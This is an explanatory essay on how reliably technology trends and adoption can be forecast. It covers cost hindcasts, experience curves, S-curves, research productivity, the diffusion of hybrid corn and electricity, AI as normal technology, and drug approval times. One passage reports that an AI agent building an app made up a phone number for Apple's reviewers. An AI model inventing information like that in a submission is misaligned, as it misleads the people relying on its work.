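Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each hindcast, they averaged the five yearly changes in six consecutive years of data to estimate the drift, then extended that trend from the last known cost. Using every possible starting year and looking up to 20 years ahead, they made 6,391 forecasts.

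If costs really follow a random walk with independent shocks, the average squared error is

average of (error/K)² = (m−1)/(m−3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The error is the actual log cost minus the forecast, K is the volatility as estimated from the data, m is the number of yearly changes used, and τ (tau) is the number of years ahead. The parts of the formula have separate causes:

- The first τ comes from future shocks, which add the same amount to the squared error every year.
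- The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m noisy changes is slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year.
- The factor (m−1)/(m−3) is there because K is also an estimate. With five changes the factor is 2, and with a long record it is close to 1.

When the forecast horizon τ is longer than the historical record m, misestimating the drift contributes more to forecast error than future shocks do.

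In the hindcasts, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, the tendency for one year of fast progress to follow another. When they allowed for it, the predicted errors agreed with the observed ones at nearly every horizon. This agreement is partly by construction, because they chose the strength of the autocorrelation to match the errors. A direct average across the technologies gives a much lower value (0.25 rather than 0.63). But they had only that one number to adjust to fit the errors at 20 horizons.

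Forecasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If the underlying rates of change often shifted, shorter records would give better forecasts because older data would be misleading. Their tests, which used earlier data to forecast later data already on record, include technologies whose trends broke suddenly, so the measured errors already reflect such breaks.

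Up to 11 years ahead, there was no significant sign that the forecasts were too optimistic. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies have records long enough to check. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a 2021 comparison in which both expert judgement and models built on Moore's and Wright's laws tended to underestimate how fast six energy technologies would get cheaper.

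### A ten-year forecast for transistors

The transistor record has 38 years of data and therefore 37 yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives

(36/34) × (10 + 100/37) ≈ 13.5

The square root of this is 3.67. Multiplying by the K of 0.24 gives a typical error of 0.88 in the log of the cost. Since e^0.88 is 2.4, the forecast cost is typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.4. That error is small compared with the fall the trend predicts over the same ten years, which is a factor of about 150. Because the log cost drops by 0.50 a year, an error of 0.88 shifts the date at which transistors reach a given price by only about 1.8 years.

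If a forecaster had estimated the same drift and volatility from only six years of data, which give five yearly changes (m = 5), the typical log error would be 1.86. That is a factor of 6.4 in cost, or about 3.7 years in the forecast date. With ten yearly changes, the error in the date would be 2.4 years. Even an infinitely long record would leave an error of 1.5 years, because future shocks are unpredictable.

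All of these figures are calculated from the simple formula, which ignores autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond's fuller version raises the error for the long record from 1.8 to about 2.4 years.

More frequent data would improve the estimate of K but not the estimate of the drift. The estimated drift is the last log cost minus the first, divided by the years between them, so the points in the middle have no effect on it. Monthly prices over the same five-year span would give a much better estimate of K and cut the error from 3.7 years to about 2.7. To estimate the drift more precisely, the forecaster has to wait for a longer record.

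The same calculation for other technologies shows that errors in cost and errors in dates behave quite differently:

| Technology | Yearly changes, m | Drift, μ | Volatility, K | Typical error in cost after ten years | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 37 | −0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 2.4 | 1.8 years |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36 | −0.45 | 0.38 | factor of 4.1 | 3.1 years |
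| DNA sequencing | 12 | −0.84 | 0.83 | factor of 51 | 4.7 years |
| Polyester fibre | 12 | −0.12 | 0.10 | factor of 1.6 | 3.9 years |
| Solar modules | 33 | −0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 1.7 | 5.6 years |

Of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing got cheaper the fastest, but its cost was also by far the hardest to forecast. Across the group, volatility tends to rise almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so a fast trend makes dates less predictable than Kurzweil's argument suggests.

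### The technologies left out

All of these error estimates apply to technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 series because they could not confirm that costs had fallen. These include crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and gas pipelines. The most extreme is nuclear electricity in the United States, which became two or three times as expensive over the period they plot, even though it was a new technology that started at about the same time as solar power.

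Dropping these 13 series makes sense if the question is how steadily technologies improve once they are improving. But Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to choose which to keep, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in 1975 could not have used that test. A technology that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for twenty might well have failed it and been dropped, along with the bad forecasts it would have produced. Farmer and Lafond did check that their results hold when they remove half of the remaining technologies at random, but this cannot show how including the 13 dropped technologies would have changed the results.

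The original 66 also overrepresent successful technologies, because most come from a database of published cost records and people seldom collect decades of prices for a product that failed. Nobody knows how many technologies looked promising for six years and then disappeared. The error formula is therefore a reasonable guide for products with a long record of improvement, but it is probably too optimistic for new ones.

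Cost per unit also leaves out changes in the unit itself. A modern transistor performs differently from one made in the 1960s, and a modern television is much better than an early one. Farmer and Lafond think their forecasts would improve if they had consistent units for everything. Making power stations cleaner and safer raised their costs, which looks like a lack of progress in a price record.

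### Forecasts from cumulative production

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the same kind of test to Wright's law, using 51 of the 53 technologies. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production, and economists call the curve of one against the other an experience curve. In the paper's model, the yearly change in log cost is proportional to the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a random shock.

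Lafond and colleagues gave the experience curves a large advantage in this test by using each industry's actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even so, the forecasts were only slightly better than those from a simple time trend, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one method made a large error for a technology, the other usually made a similar one.

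They explain this by the way cumulative production adds up. Each year adds only a modest amount to a large existing total, so the total grows smoothly even when annual production jumps around. A total that grows smoothly at a constant rate gives almost the same information as the date. For transistors, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.582 a year and the estimated w is 0.849, which together imply a drift of −0.494, close to the measured drift of −0.498.

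Some of the estimates are hard to interpret as learning. For neoprene rubber, w is 1.447, so each doubling of cumulative production should cut the cost by 63%. But at the measured growth rate a doubling takes about 46 years, and the record covers only 13. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much each industry had produced before its record began, and for slow-growing products this guess has a large effect on w. An apparently steep experience curve may be an ordinary time trend in cost divided by a very low growth rate of cumulative production.

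It is also unclear which way the causation runs. Producing more may make a product cheaper, but a cheaper product also sells more, and research may lower the cost regardless of how much is produced. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation is well established but the causal link is not. This hardly matters for a forecast that assumes current growth continues, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to subsidise a technology until it becomes cheap, because the subsidy only works if increased production lowers the cost.

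### Estimating the ceiling of an S-curve

None of these methods has a ceiling built in, so they cannot warn of one. The obvious alternative is to fit an S-curve, but the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling. In a logistic curve, the growth rate is

growth rate = k·(1 − A/L)

where A is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling, it grows only 5% more slowly than at the start. If the logistic curve in the first section's table had a ceiling of 10,000 instead of 1,000, it would stand at 64 rather than 60 after six periods. After 14 periods it would stand at about 6,200 rather than 940.

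In real data, random shocks would easily hide the early difference. Suppose a technology is as volatile as transistors and improves by an average of 0.50 a year. If its growth rate suddenly fell by 5%, detecting the change by the usual standard of two standard errors would require more than 700 years of data on each side of it. If the growth rate fell by half, about seven years on each side would be enough. But on a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen by half only when the technology is halfway to its ceiling, with one doubling left.

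It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of predicting a ceiling that does not exist, because bad years tend to come in runs due to autocorrelation, and an S-curve fitted after such a run may level off too soon.

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that the doubling time for components on a chip rose from one year to 18 months and then to two years. S-curves also fit this history, and such systems often grow in several phases. A forecaster who fitted a single S-curve after one of these slowdowns could have predicted the end of progress decades too early. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a recent test in which a plain exponential did well. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the later counts up to 2018 fell within their predicted range. But four years is a short test, and the counts could have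 stayed within that range even if growth had slowed slightly.

Knowing how a technology works is usually a better guide to how far it can improve than its past trend, because it can reveal a limit before the trend slows. Farmer and Lafond give the example of electricity from coal, where fuel makes up about 40% of the cost. A typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so engineers could at most triple its efficiency, and even doubling it would be spectacular. The price of coal has shown no long-term fall for well over a century. If that continues, fuel for a plant with doubled efficiency would still cost a fifth of today's total, even if the plant itself were free.

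### The research effort behind a steady trend

A trend can also slow without any physical ceiling, because it has become too expensive to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined this by comparing the growth of various technologies with the research that went into them. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

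The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so higher salaries alone do not count as more research. In Romer's model this ratio is constant. Bloom and colleagues tested that on individual products, industries and firms, with cases including crop yields and new drugs.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The density of transistors kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, the paper reports that research productivity, or growth relative to research effort, has fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, roughly 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

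The chip figures give a rough value for φ, the exponent for how existing technology affects further discovery. Research effort rose 18-fold in a little more than four decades, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew by about 35% a year, with both rates measured logarithmically. Dividing density growth by growth in research effort gives the returns to research effort, r, of about 5. With λ at 1, this implies a φ of about 0.8.

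A steady exponential trend in price or performance may depend on a second exponential that the chart doesn't show, such as growth in the number of researchers. At 7% a year, the number of chip researchers doubles about every ten years. A field that starts with one worker in a thousand and grows at this pace would need the entire workforce after about a century. Long before that, companies would stop hiring because the extra researchers would cost more than they bring in.

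With a φ of 0.8, the slowdown would be gradual. If research effort stayed fixed once density was doubling every two years, then after about 14 years the doubling time would have risen to four years. By then density would have grown 32-fold, compared with about 150-fold on the old trend. A forecast that extended the old trend would be only slightly off after three years but badly wrong after thirty. The same question arises for AI, where companies have been adding computing power far faster than 7% a year.

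The threshold of r = 1 for an explosion under full automation does not apply here, because doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the chip research it does. An r of 5 therefore does not imply an explosion, even though it is far above 1.

The main objection to Bloom and colleagues is that their result depends on how they measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find when the number of researchers is compared with percentage growth, but questions whether this should be the benchmark. If progress is measured in absolute terms, such as the number of transistors added to a chip, ideas have become much easier to find. Going from one billion transistors to two billion adds 1,000 times as many as going from one million to two million. If the larger step takes 18 times as many researchers, each of them still adds about 56 times as many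 transistors.

Some of the fall in research productivity may have other causes. Chip companies pay for research into lower power use and better designs as well as greater density, and a larger research workforce duplicates more work. Either could make ideas look harder to find than they are.

These are good reasons to doubt that researchers have become less productive in the everyday sense. They matter less for forecasting, because forecasts that assume a fixed doubling time predict percentage growth, which is what Bloom and colleagues measure. Chip density kept doubling on schedule only while research effort grew 18-fold, so anyone who extends such a trend should also check whether its inputs can keep growing for as long as the forecast lasts.

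## Adoption histories: how long useful inventions took to spread

Even a correct forecast of a product's price or performance doesn't establish when people will use it. The fourth premise of the argument from exponential progress is that people will use new capabilities soon after they become available. Economists have collected evidence on this since the 1950s, and hybrid corn seed was one of the first technologies they studied closely.

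### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred plants. In the 1930s the new seed yielded about 15 to 20% more than the varieties American farmers had grown until then. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each state, and in smaller districts, and fitted a logistic curve to each:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

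Here P is the share of land under hybrid seed in year t, K is the ceiling, b is how fast the seed spread, and a sets the starting date. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/b years, or a little over four years if b is 1 and nearly nine if b is 0.5. Griliches found that differences in profit explained much of the variation in K, b and a.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dates the start of adoption in each district to the year when hybrids covered 10% of the corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. A hybrid that thrives in Iowa may fail in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and plant diseases are different. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to the regions where they could sell the most seed. Good hybrids for the South did not appear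 until the mid-1940s, so many southern farmers had no hybrid worth buying for most of those 12 years.

The 10% date measures adoption, so it could partly reflect farmers' reluctance. Griliches compared it with the year hybrids first clearly beat the old varieties in local yield tests, and the two dates put the districts in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). This is good evidence that availability decided which districts came first, but it doesn't show how long farmers waited after the tests.

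Once farmers could buy good seed, how quickly they adopted it depended on how much they stood to gain. A 15 to 20% improvement adds 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only 3 to 4 on land that yields 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gain more from switching. A large difference is also easier to notice when the weather changes from year to year.

Profit affected the ceiling too. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was under hybrid seed. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the share had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because hybrids were unprofitable on the poorer land. Forecasters of adoption, unlike forecasters of performance, know an upper limit in advance, because a share cannot exceed 100%. But the actual ceiling can be far lower, and it is no easier to estimate from early data than the ceiling of a performance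 trend.

Sociologists who studied the same seed had tried to explain which farmers adopted it first by their education, personality and social status. Griliches thought such differences mostly cancel out across large areas. He admitted that the effects of low corn yields and poverty were hard to separate in the United States, but pointed out that farmers on the western edge of the Corn Belt were not especially poor and still adopted slowly.

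Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn land with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed was much higher than the share of corn land planted with it. The same gap appears with many later technologies.

### Why firms copy one another

Griliches later observed that his curve treats time as essentially given from outside. It describes how adoption rises over the years without explaining why.

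Edwin Mansfield supplied a mechanism in a 1961 paper, *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*. He followed 12 innovations among large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and the railways. Each firm that adopts a machine gives the others more information about it and more reason to fear falling behind. If the chance that a remaining firm adopts is proportional to the share of firms that already have, then

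dP/dt = b·P·(1 − P)

The solution is Griliches's curve with a ceiling of 1. Adoption is slow at first because there are few examples to copy, and slow at the end because few firms are left to adopt. Mansfield found that b was higher for more profitable innovations and lower for those that required a large investment. Half of the major coal producers had continuous mining machines after about three years, while by-product coke ovens took about 15 years to reach half of the major pig-iron producers.

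In an essay on Mansfield's work, Metcalfe distinguishes the logistic law from the logistic curve, the symmetrical S that the law produces when its rate coefficient, b, stays constant. With b at 0.5, adoption takes about five years to go from 1% to 10% and another nine to reach 90%. If the product improves enough at the 10% point to double b, the second stage takes only about four and a half years. Early adoption figures for a fast-improving technology may therefore be a poor guide to its later spread, because the early users had a worse product.

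### Adoption across countries

Later economists compared whole countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) estimated 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer digital and energy technologies and estimated 41 years.

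A forecaster can't simply add 40-odd years to a capability date. The average includes poor countries that adopted late, so it is too long for a forecast about the United States or Japan. It also counts only the years until a technology arrives in a country, so it is too short for a forecast of when most people there will use it. *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018), a blog post that quotes Comin and Mestieri's results, also reports a tenfold difference in lags between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

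Comin and Mestieri separate when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country uses it. A country might have its first telephone exchange in 1890 and still have very few telephones per person in 1960. On a graph of use over time, late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and low intensity shifts it down. They found that non-Western countries used the technologies they had adopted at about 47% of the Western intensity, after allowing for the effect of income on demand. In the newer sample, the intensity in developing economies is 53% of that in advanced ones.

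Over the two centuries, the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use widened. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in productivity between countries to differences in how technology spread, chiefly in how intensively it was used. A technology can thus be present in nearly every country before most of its economic effect has occurred.

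### Whether diffusion is speeding up

Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how quickly lagging countries catch up with the leaders once both have a technology. The gap closed by about 4% a year on average, which would halve it in 17 years. For technologies developed since 1925, it closed three times as fast as for earlier ones.

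Part of any such acceleration could be an illusion, because nobody can observe a 40-year lag in a technology that is 20 years old. Suppose a technology's true lags are spread evenly across countries between zero and 40 years, averaging 20. A researcher who studies it after 20 years and averages over the countries that have adopted it will find an average lag of only 10 years.

Average adoption lags also leave out inventions that never spread, so estimates based on them overstate a new invention's chance of spreading within a given time. The Hyperloop, a proposed transport system of pods in low-pressure tubes, has no adoption date to include in an average. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who publishes a yearly review of his technology predictions, notes that every company formed to commercialise it has shut down. If only half of promising inventions ever spread, and half of those that do need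 less than 20 years, a new one has a 25% chance of spreading within 20 years, but looking only at the successes would suggest 50%.

Leaving out failures can also make diffusion appear to speed up. A list of major technologies will include an invention from 1850 that took 60 years to spread, but omit one from 1995 that will take just as long, because it still looks like a failure. The recent entries are therefore mostly inventions that spread quickly.

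Even so, recent technologies probably did arrive faster. Mobile phones and the internet reached almost every country within a few decades, so few late adopters can be missing from those averages. The evidence that people also reach intensive use faster is much weaker. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when measured by how much people use them. The share of people with a telephone cannot exceed 100%, but calls per person can keep rising for decades.

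### How factories changed over to electricity

Electric power in factories is the best-known case of an invention that spread slowly but was eventually used intensively. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that people around 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, which generates electricity.

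Inventors had produced usable light bulbs by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. As the History News Network retells David's account, an observer in 1900 would still have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned long shafts along the ceilings. Belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Because long shafts wasted energy, owners stacked the factory on several floors around the engine and placed machines according to how much power they needed. All the shafts turned even if only a few machines were in use, and a fault in one shaft could stop much of the plant.

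At first, factory owners who bought electric motors changed as little as possible. Some replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and others used several smaller motors, each driving a group of machines through the old shafts and belts. This saved some energy, but the building and the flow of work stayed the same, so the gains were small.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so firms could build them with a lighter structure and a single floor, and arrange the machines in the order of the production steps. Workers could stop one section for repairs while the rest kept running. Managers also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, because workers in the new plants had more autonomy. Firms in different industries learned how to do this by trial and error.

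Owners had good reasons to wait, because a working steam-powered factory was worth more than its scrap value and converting it often cost more than it saved. If factories last 40 years and only new ones use the new layout, half of all factories will still have the old layout after 20 years, even if every owner sees the advantage at once. Fast-growing industries changed over earlier because they were building new plants anyway.

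Manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the early 1920s, by which time electric motors provided slightly more than half of factory power. Productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David statistically linked about half of this acceleration to the growth in motor capacity. Some of that link may reflect investment in general, since industries that build new plants also buy other new machines.

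Electrification is one case, and people chose it because it fits the pattern so well. Paul Krugman calls it a good choice but would give equal weight to two other episodes. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies, so rapid growth can come without a recent breakthrough. The boom that information technology brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early, which shows that a long wait does not guarantee a long payoff. David kept defending the comparison between electricity and computers, and *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* offers further evidence against critics who saw little in common between them.

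### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can even make productivity appear to fall. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay written after David's death, explains that firms have to spend on learning and new ways of working before they produce anything extra. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed this into a theory of measurement in a 2021 paper, *The Productivity J-Curve*. Redesigned procedures and trained staff are assets, as buildings are, but official statistics mostly omit them.

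Three hypothetical firms each have 100 workers and produce 100 units. One ignores a new technology. The other two each take ten workers off production for three years to reorganise the firm around it. The reorganisation raises output by 20% at one of them and achieves nothing at the other.

| Measured output | No adoption | Successful reorganisation | Failed reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
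| Years 1 to 3 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| From year 4 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

The successful firm loses 30 units in three years and earns them back halfway through year 5. Its output falls and then rises above the starting level, roughly in the shape of a J. During the fall, its ten reorganisers are building a valuable asset that statisticians don't count as output, so measured productivity is too low. Afterwards the asset helps the firm produce more, but statisticians don't count it as an input, so measured productivity is too high.

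For the first three years, output is the same in the successful firm and the failed one. Someone who gave the reorganisation a 50% chance of success at the start, and can see only output, should still give it 50% in year 3. So weak productivity figures soon after a technology appears are poor evidence either that it is useless or that a boom is coming. A later surge in productivity may reflect returns on old investments rather than recent improvements in the technology.

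Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investments that go with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. They inferred the value of these assets, which nobody can observe directly, from stock-market valuations, and investors can be wrong.

People can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointment, unless they state beforehand how long the dip should last. Better evidence would be how much firms spend on training and reorganisation, and whether the firms that started earliest have come out of the dip.

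### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because new methods, the applications that developers build on them, and adoption by users each have their own speed limits. Narayanan set out the stages in slides for a talk, with adoption split into early use and later adaptation:

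| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Products are less reliable than test scores imply | Trials with professional users |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
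| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

Good test results may not carry over to practical use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The model could use this information in the test data, but in hospitals a prediction that relied on it came too late to help.

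Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, which regulators often enforce, because complex models are harder to check before use. In some of these cases, another reason may be that a simple formula predicts about as well as a modern model, so an organisation loses little by keeping it. Its delay is then weak evidence of how quickly it would adopt a technology with a large advantage.

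Their argument about ordinary offices relies on how much people use AI. One survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But AI use came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The survey's estimate of the resulting productivity gain, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, is exactly a quarter of that share, which amounts to assuming that people get 25% more done while they use AI. The hours are evidence about diffusion, but the productivity gain was calculated rather than observed in economic data.

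In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis almost a tautology. It holds that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effect on society, and that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. Most people who expect rapid change could agree with that. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI's effects will take decades is a separate claim, because a chain of four steps can be quick if each step takes a few months. They base the forecast mainly on how long electricity, computers and the internet took to spread, and they attach no probabilities to it.

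### Objections to the comparison with electricity

In David's account, electrification was slow mainly because the old factories were too valuable to abandon. The comparison with AI is seriously weakened by the fact that most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need, and a few large companies build the data centres for everyone. This does not remove the entire delay, since factory owners also had to learn how to organise work in the new buildings. If half of electrification's four decades went into waiting for buildings to wear out, a technology without that problem would still take two decades.

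AI can also reach people through software they already use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not diffusion, because hundreds of millions of people can have access to a feature without using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, they note that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. They also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select the model automatically. OpenAI had removed what looked like human inertia by changing a default, without users having to change their habits. Vendors can remove this kind of obstacle quickly, but giving people better chatbot answers is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm.

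Epoch AI, in *After the ChatGPT Moment*, concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, and cites ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that comparison misleading. Social networks such as Instagram and Facebook grow slowly at first because they are of little use until people's friends join, while a chatbot is useful on the first day. They add that ChatGPT apparently took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Its growth later picked up again, so the slowdown did not mean that adoption was near its limit. Their stronger argument is that two months is too short to tell whether people have changed how they work.

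The most important objection is that AI might do its own integration work, which electric motors and seed could not. An AI system can in principle read a firm's documents, connect its databases, write the training material and answer the staff's questions, much as Patel argued in his interview with Amodei. Most of the South's delay in adopting hybrid corn came from the need to breed new hybrids for each region. If AI can adapt itself to each new industry, the corresponding delay could shrink from years to weeks.

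Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system cannot learn it by reading. Developers may have to learn from experience separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm, and privacy rules limit how much they can share. Many other obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the cost of the delay is obvious. Earlier software has already sped up many of the easy parts of office work, so the remaining delays often come from waiting for another person or agency to make a decision.

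This answer is convincing for work that depends on outside approval, but less so for unwritten knowledge, because new employees also start without it and learn it by asking questions and making mistakes. Whether AI systems can do the same depends on their capability, so better models could weaken this part of the argument.

In a 2026 experiment that bears on both points, Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers asked an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that the agent succeeded after two errors, one of which required a person to step in. It lost track of where it had stored the login details, and it invented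 a phone number for the reviewers. Building and submitting the app cost about $25. The whole experiment cost about $1,000, because the agent used most of its computing budget to check whether the app's status had changed.

Although this was a single trial with a simple product, the agent did much of the tedious non-coding work that people often cite as a barrier to automation, but it could not speed up Apple's review.

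### Changes in the argument since 2025

In their May 2026 newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan accept the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Their position on self-improving AI has changed more. In their 2025 guide, they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. Narayanan now takes the possibility seriously in his 2026 essay on the future of work. They still claim that effects on jobs will be slow, and restated this in May. They had always said that this claim does not depend on how fast AI methods improve.

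This makes the claim hard to refute with news about capabilities, so it has to be tested against evidence about use. The forecast that adoption will take decades would be doubtful if large, established firms in many industries reorganised their work around AI within a few years and their early gains lasted. A slow start would be weaker support for the forecast than it seems, because the early years of a logistic curve and of a J-curve look slow in any case.

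Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, discusses how AI compares with earlier general-purpose technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them about the labour market but is much more worried about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, they acknowledge that their argument about slow diffusion does not cover misuse. Attackers can use a new capability almost as soon as it exists, because they do not have to retrain a workforce, rebuild a factory or persuade a legal department.

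## Case studies: approval, liability and permits

Law-abiding users of a new technology often need a regulator's approval, a permit, or at least clarity about who pays when something goes wrong. People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite drugs, nuclear power and driverless cars as technologies that rules held back.

A rule delays a technology only if people would have used it sooner without the rule. Suppose engineers need until 2030 to make a machine reliable and can apply for its permit in the meantime. If the permit is granted in 2028, it causes no delay. If it is granted in 2033, it causes three years of delay. Rules can also act indirectly, by making a product more expensive or by discouraging companies from starting at all, and these effects don't show up in application dates.

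### New drugs and Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the tools for finding new drugs improved greatly as DNA sequencing, automated screening of chemicals and computer-aided design came into wide use. Some tools became cheaper by orders of magnitude. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall in total. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards).

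New drugs did not stop arriving. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later essay for the OECD, notes that the FDA approved 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while companies spent more and more on each. The 2012 paper offered four explanations:

- **Better than the Beatles:** a new drug has to compete with every good old one, as if each new song had to beat the whole Beatles catalogue.
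- **The cautious regulator:** agencies add requirements after each safety scandal and seldom remove them.
- **Throwing money at it:** profitable companies hired more people and ran more projects than the results justified.
- **Brute force:** companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in patients.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. But a single stricter law would lower the productivity of drug research only once. To halve it every nine years, regulators would have had to keep tightening the rules for decades.

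The FDA's own review is also a small part of the total time for trials and approval. Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* gives an average of 11.7 months out of 101.5 for drugs approved between 2014 and 2018, so instant approval would have saved less than 12%. Reviews were 1.9 months shorter than in 2008–2013, but the total grew by 4.8 months because the trials took longer.

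The law also requires trials, so the review time understates the effect of rules. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a typical drug takes 9.1 years from its first human trial to approval. Drugs with accelerated approval, which can rely on an early sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, took 3.0 years less (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5). A lower standard of proof might therefore remove up to a third of the time. The saving could be smaller because the FDA reserves this route for serious diseases with a usable early sign, where trials may be shorter anyway.

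More recent figures are less encouraging. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) describes a study that followed drugs from first human testing to insurance coverage. Among the latest US approvals, expedited drugs took a median of 9.35 years and standard drugs took 9.22 years. This comparison covers several expedited routes and, unlike the estimate by Brown and colleagues, does not adjust for differences between the drugs.

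Companies cause some of the delay. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* found median review times of 9.2 to 14.1 months at five regulators. Companies' delays in applying for approval varied much more, from a median of zero in the United States to 18.5 months in Australia.

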